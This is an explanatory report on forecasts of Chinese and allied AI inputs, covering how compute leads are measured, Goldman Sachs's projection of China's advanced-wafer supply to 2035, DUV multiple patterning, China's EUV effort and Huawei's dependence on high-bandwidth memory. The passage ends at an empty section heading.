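# Forecasts of Chinese and Allied AI Inputs Through the 2030s

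## What counts as an AI input and how a lead is measured

AI inputs are the chips, memory, electricity, investment and trained people that a country needs to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Governments, companies and research groups publish forecasts of how much of each input China will have in later years, and how much the United States and its democratic allies will have. Chips get most of the attention because they determine how much computing power, or compute, each side can use to train and run AI models.

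The inputs depend on one another. Factories turn silicon into AI processors (chips designed for AI calculations) and join them to the memory that feeds them. Turning the processors into working data centres takes money and electricity. People design the chips and the models, and other people use them. Adding the inputs into one total makes little sense because a shortage of one holds back all the others. Some substitution is possible. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI processors, makes up for weaker chips by wiring many more of them together, though the research group Epoch AI notes in its study of Huawei's chip roadmap that the larger systems use more power and lose time to communication between chips.

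The allied side means the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Few forecasts use exactly this list. Many compare China with the United States alone, and some compare individual companies, as Epoch AI does with Huawei and Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the AI processor market. The choice of comparison matters most in manufacturing. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and two of Nvidia's three memory suppliers are South Korean, so a count of American factories alone would miss much of the allied supply.

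Assigning a chip to one side is difficult because its design and parts can come from different countries. Huawei's main AI processor of 2025 was a Chinese design with silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Finished chips can also be counted in different ways. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview counts them by location, and puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's record of chip owners counts them by owner, who is often not the user. A Chinese company that rents processors in a data centre abroad adds to Chinese use but not to the number of chips in China. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling excludes such rentals.

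### From wafers to processors

A chip factory starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds circuits on them layer by layer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the central step. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. This printing with light is called lithography. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. China cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, the government rules that forbid or license the sale of such equipment abroad. Chinese factories can still print fairly fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this makes production slower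 and more expensive.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Its name, such as "7-nanometre", no longer gives the size of any part of the chip, but a lower number means more densely packed transistors, the switches that do the calculating. An advanced node is one of the 7-nanometre class or finer.

A factory's size is usually measured by the number of wafers it starts each month. Converting wafers to working chips requires two more numbers: how many chips fit on a wafer, and the yield, which is the share of them that work. Yield falls steeply as chips get larger. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, with D defects per square millimetre, the probability that a chip of area A has none is about e^(−D×A). In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on an AI chip of 800 square millimetres. A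 factory with respectable yields on phone chips may therefore get very few working AI processors from the same number of wafers.

Memory supply can also limit how many AI processors a country makes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, close enough for thousands of tiny wires to carry data between them. Suppose a country starts 10,000 advanced wafers a month, fits 60 large chips on each, and gets a yield of 50%. It makes 300,000 good chips a month, enough for 150,000 processors if each uses two. But if each processor also needs eight stacks of HBM and the country has only 400,000 stacks a month, it can finish only 50,000 processors, and doubling its wafer capacity would not increase that number.

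Forecasters have to run this calculation for every component. Epoch AI's work on supply constraints converts chip volumes into wafers, packaging and memory because, as its *AI chip components documentation* explains, counts of finished chips do not show which component is scarce. HBM is also made from wafers, but in a different kind of factory, so a figure in wafers per month means little without knowing whether it refers to processors or memory.

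### The H100-equivalent

Processors differ so much in speed that a plain count misleads. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI processors as Nvidia in 2026, with less than 4% of the compute. To add up unlike chips, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of each chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

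An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, a coarse format that AI models tolerate well. Epoch AI compares sixteen-bit speeds instead for an older Huawei chip that lacks the eight-bit format.

The unit measures only arithmetic. It leaves out the rate at which a chip reads its memory and the speed of its links to neighbouring chips, though *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists both. The omission matters more for some chips than others. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half the arithmetic of an H100 but reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, so it counts as 0.5 of an H100 on the usual measure and 1.2 on memory speed. When a chatbot writes a long answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so memory speed is probably the better guide for that work. The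 choice of measure also makes a large difference to the projected lead in total production. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will out-produce it in 2028 by about 100 times in arithmetic and 32 times in memory speed.

Software has the opposite effect. Nvidia's is much more mature, so its customers get more of each chip's rated speed, and Epoch AI warns in its introduction to the chip-owner data that rated speeds may not reflect what Huawei and Nvidia chips deliver in practice. An H100-equivalent count can therefore understate China's position on memory-heavy work and overstate it on work that Huawei's software handles badly, and nobody has a single factor that corrects for both.

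Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposed an index for inference, the running of trained models, that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while rated eight-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The choice of unit can therefore change the trend in a lead as well as its size.

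### Why a lead can widen and narrow at once

A lead can narrow as a ratio while widening as an absolute gap. Suppose the allied side has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and some years later they have 300 and 50. The ratio of allied to Chinese compute has fallen from 10 to 6, but the absolute gap has grown from 90 to 250. Epoch AI projects the same pattern for Nvidia and Huawei between 2026 and 2028, with the ratio halving from about 200 to about 100 while the absolute gap roughly quadruples.

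The ratio suits questions about shares, such as how much of the world's AI work runs on each side's machines, while the gap suits questions about what the leader can do in addition to everything the follower does. Judging whether China can train a model of a given size requires China's own quantity, which neither measure provides.

A second ambiguity comes from time. A stock is the amount in use at a given date and a flow is the amount added per year. Installed compute, power plants and the research workforce are stocks; chip output, yearly investment and new graduates are flows. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

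| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allied flow (added in the year) | 60 | 80 |
| Chinese flow | 6 | 10 |
| Ratio of flows | 10 | 8 |
| Allied stock (at year's end) | 100 | 180 |
| Chinese stock | 20 | 30 |
| Ratio of stocks | 5 | 6 |

China is catching up in yearly additions but falling behind in total stock. The new ratio of allied to Chinese stock is an average of the old stock ratio and the latest ratio of yearly additions, weighted by the Chinese quantities. If China has 20 units to the allies' 100 (a ratio of 5) and adds 10 to their 80 (a ratio of 8), the new stock ratio is (20 × 5 + 10 × 8) ÷ 30 = 6. The stock ratio rises as long as the ratio of additions is above it, even if the ratio of additions is falling.

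Old chips also drop out of the stock. In the methodology for its chip sales data, Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. The longer chips last, the more the stock depends on purchases from years back and the less closely it follows recent flows.

### Growth rates and the date of parity

If the allied quantity multiplies by a factor a each year and the Chinese one by a factor c, the ratio after t years is

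R(t) = R(0) × (a/c)^t

where R(0) is the ratio today. When c is larger than a, the ratio shrinks and eventually reaches 1, which is parity. Setting R(t) to 1 and solving for t gives

t = ln R(0) / ln(c/a)

If c equals a, the ratio stays constant, and if c is less than a, the ratio grows, so the formula gives no date in either case.

If the allied side starts with ten times as much of an input as China and doubles it every year, while China multiplies its own by 2.5 every year, China catches up in t = ln 10 / ln 1.25 = 2.303 / 0.223, or about 10.3 years. The ratio falls to 3.3 after five years. But the absolute gap grows for the first nine years and closes only after that, so judged by the gap alone, China would appear to be falling behind for most of the period.

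The date of parity is far more sensitive to the growth factors than to the starting ratio. Lowering China's growth factor from 2.5 to 2.2 moves parity from 10 years away to 24, while raising it to 3 brings parity in under 6. An error of 15% in the starting ratio shifts the date by only seven or eight months. Errors of about that size are to be expected even in good data. For example, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices, and its count of Blackwell-generation chips was about 15% below the number Nvidia's chief executive disclosed.

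The growth factors are also the part that nobody can observe in advance, and they seldom stay constant. An industry that starts from almost nothing grows very fast at first. Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increases its wafers for HBM sixfold during 2026 and less than twofold in each of the next two years. Using the 2026 figure in the parity formula would give a date that is much too early.

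### Four kinds of forecast

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that past growth will continue. This needs little data and makes a useful baseline, but it does not model factories, power lines or laws, so it cannot show when growth will hit a limit. The result also depends on the starting year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI's chip production data, which start in 2022 and include the surge, show total capacity growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Part of the difference may come from what each series counts. Over ten years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of 16.

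A model of planned capacity starts with a list of the factories or data centres that companies are building or have announced, then applies yields, delays and shares. Epoch AI's Huawei model estimates finished processors from memory wafers this way, with a lag of five months between starting the wafer and finishing the chip. Such a model can show which component will be scarce and when, but it is only as complete as the announcements it draws on, and China announces less. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, charts planned AI computing clusters through 2030 but leaves China off that chart because it lacks information. The chart's last year is its least reliable because the 2030 total includes many projects with no announced date.

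Official targets come from governments and companies. Huawei, for example, aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, using stacked layers of older circuitry. Targets are good evidence of where an organisation plans to spend money but weak evidence of what it will produce. Target dates can also move earlier or later. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report that Huawei presented an accelerated roadmap in September 2026, while some of Nvidia's next systems have reportedly slipped to 2028.

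A conditional scenario describes what would follow if some assumption held. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China would cut the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a four-bit number format. The range shows how much that one policy matters. It has no probability attached, so quoting either end as a prediction would be a mistake.

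Most detailed forecasts stop at 2028 or 2030, because companies rarely commit to factories and data centres much further ahead. Epoch AI models Huawei's output year by year to 2028, then makes a rough calculation for 2030 using optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. It compares that 2030 figure with Nvidia's output in 2028, so the result is a minimum for the gap in that scenario, since Nvidia's output will presumably grow in the intervening two years. Figures for 2035 have to come from a trend, a target or a scenario, and a forecast to 2035 may switch from one of these to another partway along the same line on a chart.

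## China's advanced chip factories to 2035

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs published one of the few forecasts of a Chinese AI input that extend to 2035. The bank expects China's supply of advanced-node wafers, from which AI processors are made, to grow more than fortyfold in ten years. Chinese factories would have to achieve this without EUV machines, so the forecast depends on how much they can produce with an older, more laborious method of printing circuits.

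### Fine patterns from DUV machines

Most of the lithography machines come from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the field. They are immersion DUV machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* puts the limit of a single exposure at 28-nanometre-class patterns. To reach 7 nanometres, a factory has to pattern the same layer several times, a process called multiple patterning.

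In the simplest form of multiple patterning, the factory splits a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in between. The two sets must align precisely, because even a small error can ruin the transistors underneath.

The densest layers need a different method. The machine prints widely spaced temporary ridges, and the factory deposits a thin film on both sides of each ridge and then etches the ridge away, leaving two narrow lines. Doing this twice gives four lines. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online book, explains that a machine with 193-nanometre light can in principle draw a 20-nanometre line this way. The lines are parallel and unbroken, but a circuit needs gaps in them. The industry website SemiWiki notes that one cut removes sections only from alternate lines, and that at tight spacings each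 of the two sets of lines needs two masks for its cuts. With the mask for the ridges, that makes five. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, also finds a maximum of five masks for one layer in a patent application by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

Each extra exposure adds a round of coating, developing, etching and cleaning. *The Fab visualizations* cites industry estimates of about nine exposure steps with EUV for 7-nanometre logic and 30 to 34 with DUV, but it gives no source for them, so they are only a rough guide. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, or about 238,000 exposures in a 30-day month if it never stops. At 30 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 7,900 finished wafers a month, though a real factory would get fewer.

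Yield falls because the losses from each exposure compound. If each of 24 extra exposures ruined 1% of the chips (an invented figure), the factory would lose 21% of them. At 2%, it would lose 38%.

Using DUV instead of EUV raises costs largely because more chips are lost to defects. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) compared several DUV and EUV methods with all yield losses set to zero, and found similar costs per wafer. EUV's advantage was that it lost fewer chips and took less time. When SMIC's 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones went into production, the company's gross margin fell from about 21% to under 14% in a year. This is consistent with a cost penalty from using DUV, but SMIC's accounts do not separate that penalty from other costs. Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker* reports that SMIC's executives mostly blamed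 the depreciation of new equipment, while the analyst Richard Windsor blamed multiple patterning.

SMIC can probably bear the extra cost, since its customers have few other places to go. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes Chinese chip designers queuing for the same production lines. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its net profit nearly tripled. Those figures cover all of SMIC's chips, both older and advanced.

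Multiple patterning is a well-proven way to make advanced chips without EUV. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, by the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, notes that TSMC and Intel both made 7-nanometre products without EUV, and expects that multiple patterning could take SMIC to 5 nanometres and perhaps 3, with lower yields and at higher cost. SMIC's latest process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to an estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that does use EUV, fits 108 million. SemiAnalysis agrees on the density but finds N+3 behind N6 on cost and maturity.

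Sources disagree on whether N+3 suits AI processors. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) says the process works for phone chips but predicts low yields on the much larger chips that data centres use. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Huawei's latest AI processors already use it. Both can be true, since a factory can sell chips from a process with poor yields if buyers will pay enough.

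### The Goldman Sachs forecast

*China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, gives Goldman's main forecasts. Goldman expects Chinese supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below to grow by 46% a year from 2025 to 2035, and Chinese demand by 17% a year. Supply would reach 410,000 wafers a month by 2035, and demand 619,000. The share of demand that Chinese factories cannot meet would fall from 92% to 34%.

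The 2025 quantities follow from the growth rates. Over ten years, growth of 46% a year multiplies supply by about 44 (1.46^10), and growth of 17% a year multiplies demand by about 4.8.

| Wafers per month | 2025 (worked backwards) | 2035 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese supply | 9,300 | 410,000 |
| Chinese demand | 129,000 | 619,000 |
| Unmet demand | 120,000 | 209,000 |
| Unmet share | 93% | 34% |

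The one-point difference from Goldman's 92% is due to rounding. By 2035, the unmet share of China's demand for AI processor wafers falls by almost two thirds, but the shortfall in wafers grows by about three quarters. China would therefore need more foreign wafers than it does now, or have to go without.

Goldman probably counts supply after yield losses, which would explain why its implied 2025 supply is only 9,000 to 10,000 wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called the estimate conservative. Goldman assumes that SMIC's yield is 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. If the 2025 yield was also about 23%, 45,000 wafers contained as many working chips as 10,350 defect-free wafers, which is close to the implied figure. *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM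 Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026) also describes yield improvements as one of the two drivers of Goldman's supply growth, and higher yield would not increase a count of raw wafers.

The 2035 figure of 410,000 wafers fits Goldman's forecast less well. Goldman expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year from 2026 through 2031, and then 20,000 a year through 2035. Starting from 45,000, SMIC would reach 305,000 to 425,000. At a yield of 75%, that equals 229,000 to 319,000 perfect wafers, well short of 410,000. Supplying 410,000 after losses would take a capacity of about 547,000, so other Chinese factories would have to contribute between 120,000 and 240,000 of that capacity.

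The figures can also be reconciled if Goldman counts raw wafers and starts from a base of only 10,000. The highest additions would then bring SMIC to 390,000 by 2035, and other factories would need to provide just 20,000. Nikkei Asia's sources put China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers, which gives this reading some support. The first reading still seems more likely because of the role Goldman gives to yield, but it requires a large industry outside SMIC.

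If the first reading is right and yield stalls at 50%, the same 547,000 wafers of capacity would provide only 273,000 after losses. The shortfall in 2035 would then be 56% instead of 34%, although supply would still have grown by 40% a year. If the figures instead count raw wafers, the total would stay at 410,000, but those wafers would produce a third fewer working chips than expected.

Raising yield from 50% to 75% requires a slightly larger proportional cut in defect density than raising it from 23% to 50%, even though the gain in percentage points is smaller. Under the yield formula given earlier, e^(−D×A), the move from 23% to 50% requires cutting defect density by 53% on a chip of fixed size, and reaching 75% requires cutting the remaining density by another 58%. A yield of 75% is physically reasonable, since TSMC's yields can exceed 90%, depending on the chip, but TSMC has better machines.

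Designers can also raise yield by making chips smaller. Halving the area of a chip that yields 23% would raise its yield to 48% without any improvement in the factory, because the new yield is the square root of the old one. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses this approach, in which Huawei would use advanced packaging to join smaller chips together. Each processor would then need more chips, and the packaging would cause further losses.

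Most of the building happens early, and supply in the later years depends much more on yield. Growth at the average rate of 46% a year would bring supply to about 62,000 wafers in 2030, but Goldman's assumptions about SMIC imply between 195,000 and 295,000 wafers of capacity at the end of that year, or 98,000 to 148,000 after losses at a 50% yield.

Goldman measures its 34% shortfall against Chinese demand, so changes in allied output would not affect it. The shortfall is sensitive to the demand forecast, which has attracted less attention than the supply side. If demand grew by 25% a year instead of 17%, it would reach 1.2 million wafers in 2035, and the same Chinese supply would leave 66% of it unmet.

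China's advanced factories make 7-nanometre-class chips, while TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. TSMC's newer chips have denser transistors, which allow more computation from the same area of silicon. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that an average Huawei processor has less than a sixth of the compute of an average Nvidia one, although part of that gap comes from differences in design and in the amount of silicon per processor. If Chinese factories stay at the 7-nanometre class while TSMC moves on, China could narrow the gap in wafer production and still fall further behind in compute.

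### Plans, capacity estimates and targets for 2030

Nikkei Asia reports official ambitions that go well beyond Goldman's forecast by 2030. Two of its sources said that China aims to raise advanced output to 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and one of them spoke of a further 500,000 by 2030. Goldman's assumptions for SMIC alone are higher than the estimates of Patel and colleagues, and at the end of 2027 they are slightly above the reported plan too. By 2030 the plan is at least twice as large:

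| Advanced wafers per month | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, SMIC only | 60,000 | 80,000 | no figure |
| Goldman's additions to a base of 45,000, SMIC only | 75,000–95,000 | 105,000–145,000 | 195,000–295,000 |
| Plans reported by Nikkei Asia, all factories | no figure | about 100,000 | 600,000 |

At Goldman's 50% yield, 600,000 wafers would amount to 300,000 after losses. At Goldman's growth rate, Chinese demand would be about 282,000 in 2030, so meeting the plan would end the shortage that year, whereas Goldman still expects a third of demand to go unmet in 2035. The 600,000 figure comes from a single anonymous source, which is weak evidence for such a large number, and Nikkei Asia itself doubts that China can get the tools.

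The factories outside SMIC matter for both the plan and the forecast. SMIC developed its advanced production in Shanghai and is copying it in Beijing. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, used to concentrate on older chips but is now also pursuing advanced ones, with some technical help from Huawei. In southern China, PengXinWei runs development and test lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded only in late 2023, aims to make chips finer than 10 nanometres. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also mention reports that the Huawei-linked factories together could out-produce SMIC as early as 2026. Output close to that level would easily account for the 120,000 to 240,000 wafers missing from the reconstruction of Goldman's figure. But these companies publish very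 little, and a fully equipped factory may still take years to produce good chips.

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) describes a separate target for the whole chip industry. In a five-year roadmap, 13 Chinese industry executives call for domestic supply to cover 80% of the country's needs by 2030. How ambitious this is depends on how self-sufficiency is defined. TrendForce cites a rate of 33% for 2024, counting only supply from Chinese companies, while Kim reports a Goldman figure of about 70% for June 2026, based on production volume. According to a forum summary of the executives' paper, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, the target excludes chips that China imports and then re-exports inside other products, which makes it easier to reach. These rates are a poor guide to China's AI chip supply. Production volume consists mostly of cheap, older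 chips, and Goldman expects domestic supply to cover only 66% of demand for advanced wafers even in 2035.

In the roadmap, the executives aim for stable production at 14 nanometres and a trial 7-nanometre line with only Chinese equipment by 2030. If the industry hopes for only a trial line by then, most of the planned 600,000 wafers would have to come from lines that use foreign machines.

The research firm Yole forecasts that China's share of the world's foundry capacity will rise from 21% to 30% by 2030, overtaking Taiwan's as the largest. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030* notes that the forecast does not separate advanced factories from old ones and appears to leave out American factories still under construction. The same article puts Chinese production of all kinds of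 chips at about 10 million wafers a month in 2025. SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers are at most about 1% of that. China could easily reach Yole's 30% by building factories for car and appliance chips, without making any more AI processors.

### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese chip factories have money for equipment. Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026) reports that Goldman expects capital spending on Chinese chipmaking to reach $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than it had forecast a year earlier. Such a large revision in one year is a reason to treat any projection to 2035 as provisional.

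Estimates of the Chinese-made share of equipment vary. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives the Chinese industry association's figure of 35% of factory purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Goldman puts the share at 26% in 2025 and expects it to reach 38% by 2028, only three percentage points above the association's figure for 2025. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites Goldman's estimate that the Chinese market for these tools will be worth $60.7 billion in 2028. At Goldman's forecast share, foreign suppliers would sell about $38 billion of tools to China that year, if their governments allowed it.

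Chinese toolmakers have made uneven progress across types of machine. They have more than 40% of the home market in etching and in depositing thin films, the steps that multiple patterning uses most heavily after exposure. They have 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most of their sales are for older chips and packaging. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025. SiCarrier, a company with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 different tools at one trade fair. Since the end of 2025, a rule has required new factory capacity to take at least half its equipment from Chinese suppliers, which guarantees buyers for tools that factories might otherwise avoid. But in March 2026 the heads of several firms, including Naura, called the sector "small, fragmented, and weak".

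Lithography is the most important weak point. Potkin's July 2026 article *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of the first Chinese immersion DUV machines to go into production. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, so China's planned output for 2027 would be about 12% of ASML's. Some critical parts still come from Japan. JP Morgan analysts warned that making a few machines is very different from making machines that hold their alignment and speed over thousands of wafers, and nobody has published figures on that performance for the Chinese model.

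Forecasts of when these machines will matter differ by several years. TrendForce reports that the Swiss bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a date in the mid-2030s. The forecasts differ partly because UBS is predicting when the machines will be produced, while AI Futures Project is predicting when factories will use them at large commercial scale for 7-nanometre chips, which is much more demanding. A Chinese machine could be common in factories for 28-nanometre chips years before it was accurate enough for the repeated exposures of one layer that 7-nanometre chips need.

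### The EUV effort

China is also trying to build EUV machines, which would remove most of the extra exposures. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts from old ASML equipment and second-hand markets. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips. The government aims to make some by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

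The largest problem that Reuters describes is optics. EUV machines need extremely precise mirrors, and ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which no Chinese company matches. China's light sources are also weak. Each patch of a wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a dim source makes the machine slow. Tom's Hardware reports about 100 watts from a group in Harbin, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines, which would mean exposures six times as long. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a source said to have 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), a report in the trade paper Digitimes, puts it three to five years from mass production. Experts who spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could have a viable machine within a decade.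 They suspected that such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

AI Futures Project based its dates on how long ASML took. One method takes the time from the start of the industry's effort to commercial use and adds it to the date China's effort began. The other matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there.

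| Milestone | Method | ASML's interval | Chinese starting year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm at commercial scale | Whole industry | 27–30 years | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| | Matching machine | 8–11 years | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm at commercial scale | Whole industry | 23 years | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| | Matching machine | 12–14 years | 2025 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are consistent with the ones from Reuters, because a prototype could print a few working chips in 2030 while its successors could still need most of another decade to run reliably in a factory. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips came only in 2019.

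The ranges understate the uncertainty because they cover only doubts about which years to compare and assume that China moves at ASML's pace. They also rely on a single precedent, so changing one judgement can move the result by years. AI Futures Project treats the Shenzhen machine as equivalent to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008. Matching it to the 2001 prototype instead would give 2044. If China took half as long as ASML did to progress from the demonstration tools, the result would be 2031 or 2032.

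China could plausibly move faster than ASML did, because an imitator knows which approaches worked. ASML spent time on a xenon light source before switching to tin, and China can start with tin. Former ASML staff bring undocumented knowledge, and the Shenzhen team has about 100 recent graduates disassembling and reassembling machines. State funding removes the risk that ASML's suppliers faced when investing in parts for a machine that might never sell. AI Futures Project also cites espionage, AI help with software and experiments, and the chance that an alternative light source succeeds.

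Other differences favour a slower pace. ASML developed EUV alongside TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in the company and ran real wafers through its early machines, whereas Chinese factories have avoided domestic lithography whenever they could buy from ASML. China's suppliers are also weak in photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer, with less than 1% of the market even for the types used in two common kinds of DUV machine. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) names photoresist and high-quality silicon wafers as likely bottlenecks. While China's advantages mostly shorten research, these drawbacks mostly lengthen the period between a working prototype and a dependable production machine. That period took ASML more than a decade, so early chips from Shenzhen would be weaker evidence of a short timeline than they might seem.

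If AI Futures Project is roughly right, Chinese EUV will arrive after 2035, too late to matter much to Goldman's forecast. The date of Chinese DUV matters a great deal, because SMIC makes between 69% and 79% of its assumed additions by the end of 2031, before AI Futures Project expects domestic machines to handle 7-nanometre production at scale. Those factories would have to run mainly on ASML machines. At the theoretical speed worked out earlier, 547,000 wafers a month would need about 70 of ASML's best immersion machines, and perhaps twice as many in practice. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, though memory and older chips need many of those. It can also still buy ASML's NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre chips. The expansion is therefore feasible with imported machines if China can keep buying and repairing them. A bill before the US Congress would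 forbid China's leading chipmakers from doing either. If UBS is right about Chinese DUV, domestic machines could start to take over part of the work around 2030.

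## China's output of AI processors and their memory

China could make many more AI processors than it does if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Chinese-made HBM would let Huawei finish about 300,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, while the available logic silicon would be enough for more than 5 million. Forecasts of China's AI chip output over the next few years therefore depend mostly on how much HBM it is expected to have.

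Epoch AI modelled Huawei's output on that basis. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The gap is much larger in computing power, where Nvidia would produce about 26 times as much as Huawei (23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000). Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the company would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

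### Where Huawei's memory comes from

Epoch AI matched each source of memory to the processor it fits. The H100-equivalents below are based on the chips' rated speeds. Either version of the Ascend 950 is rated at about 0.5 of an H100, and the older, larger 910C at about 0.8.

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
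| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign HBM therefore supports about 43% of Huawei's compute in 2026, and Chinese HBM only 14%.

Most of the foreign memory comes from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese firms built up before American export controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the month between when the controls were announced and when they were enforced. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 166 million gigabytes, and used about 122 million by the end of 2025. The remainder is enough for 280,000 processors. Smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000. Epoch AI expects all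 of it to be gone by the end of 2026.

The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI took the revenue of two Samsung distributors alleged to have sold restricted HBM to China and treated everything above the normal level as smuggling. It then converted that revenue to memory at $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this channel had already closed. If nothing replaced it, Huawei would lose the 80,000 processors in the last row, about 5% of its 2026 units.

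The 950PR accounts for half the units and needs no HBM. It probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind found in phones, and reads it at half the speed of a 910C. That speed is tolerable for the first stage of answering a query, when the model processes the user's text and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Writing out the answer needs faster memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and forecast that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. They were about right on the supply of Chinese HBM, if Epoch AI's estimate is correct, but they did not expect Huawei to design a high-volume chip that doesn't need it.

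### From memory wafers to H100-equivalents

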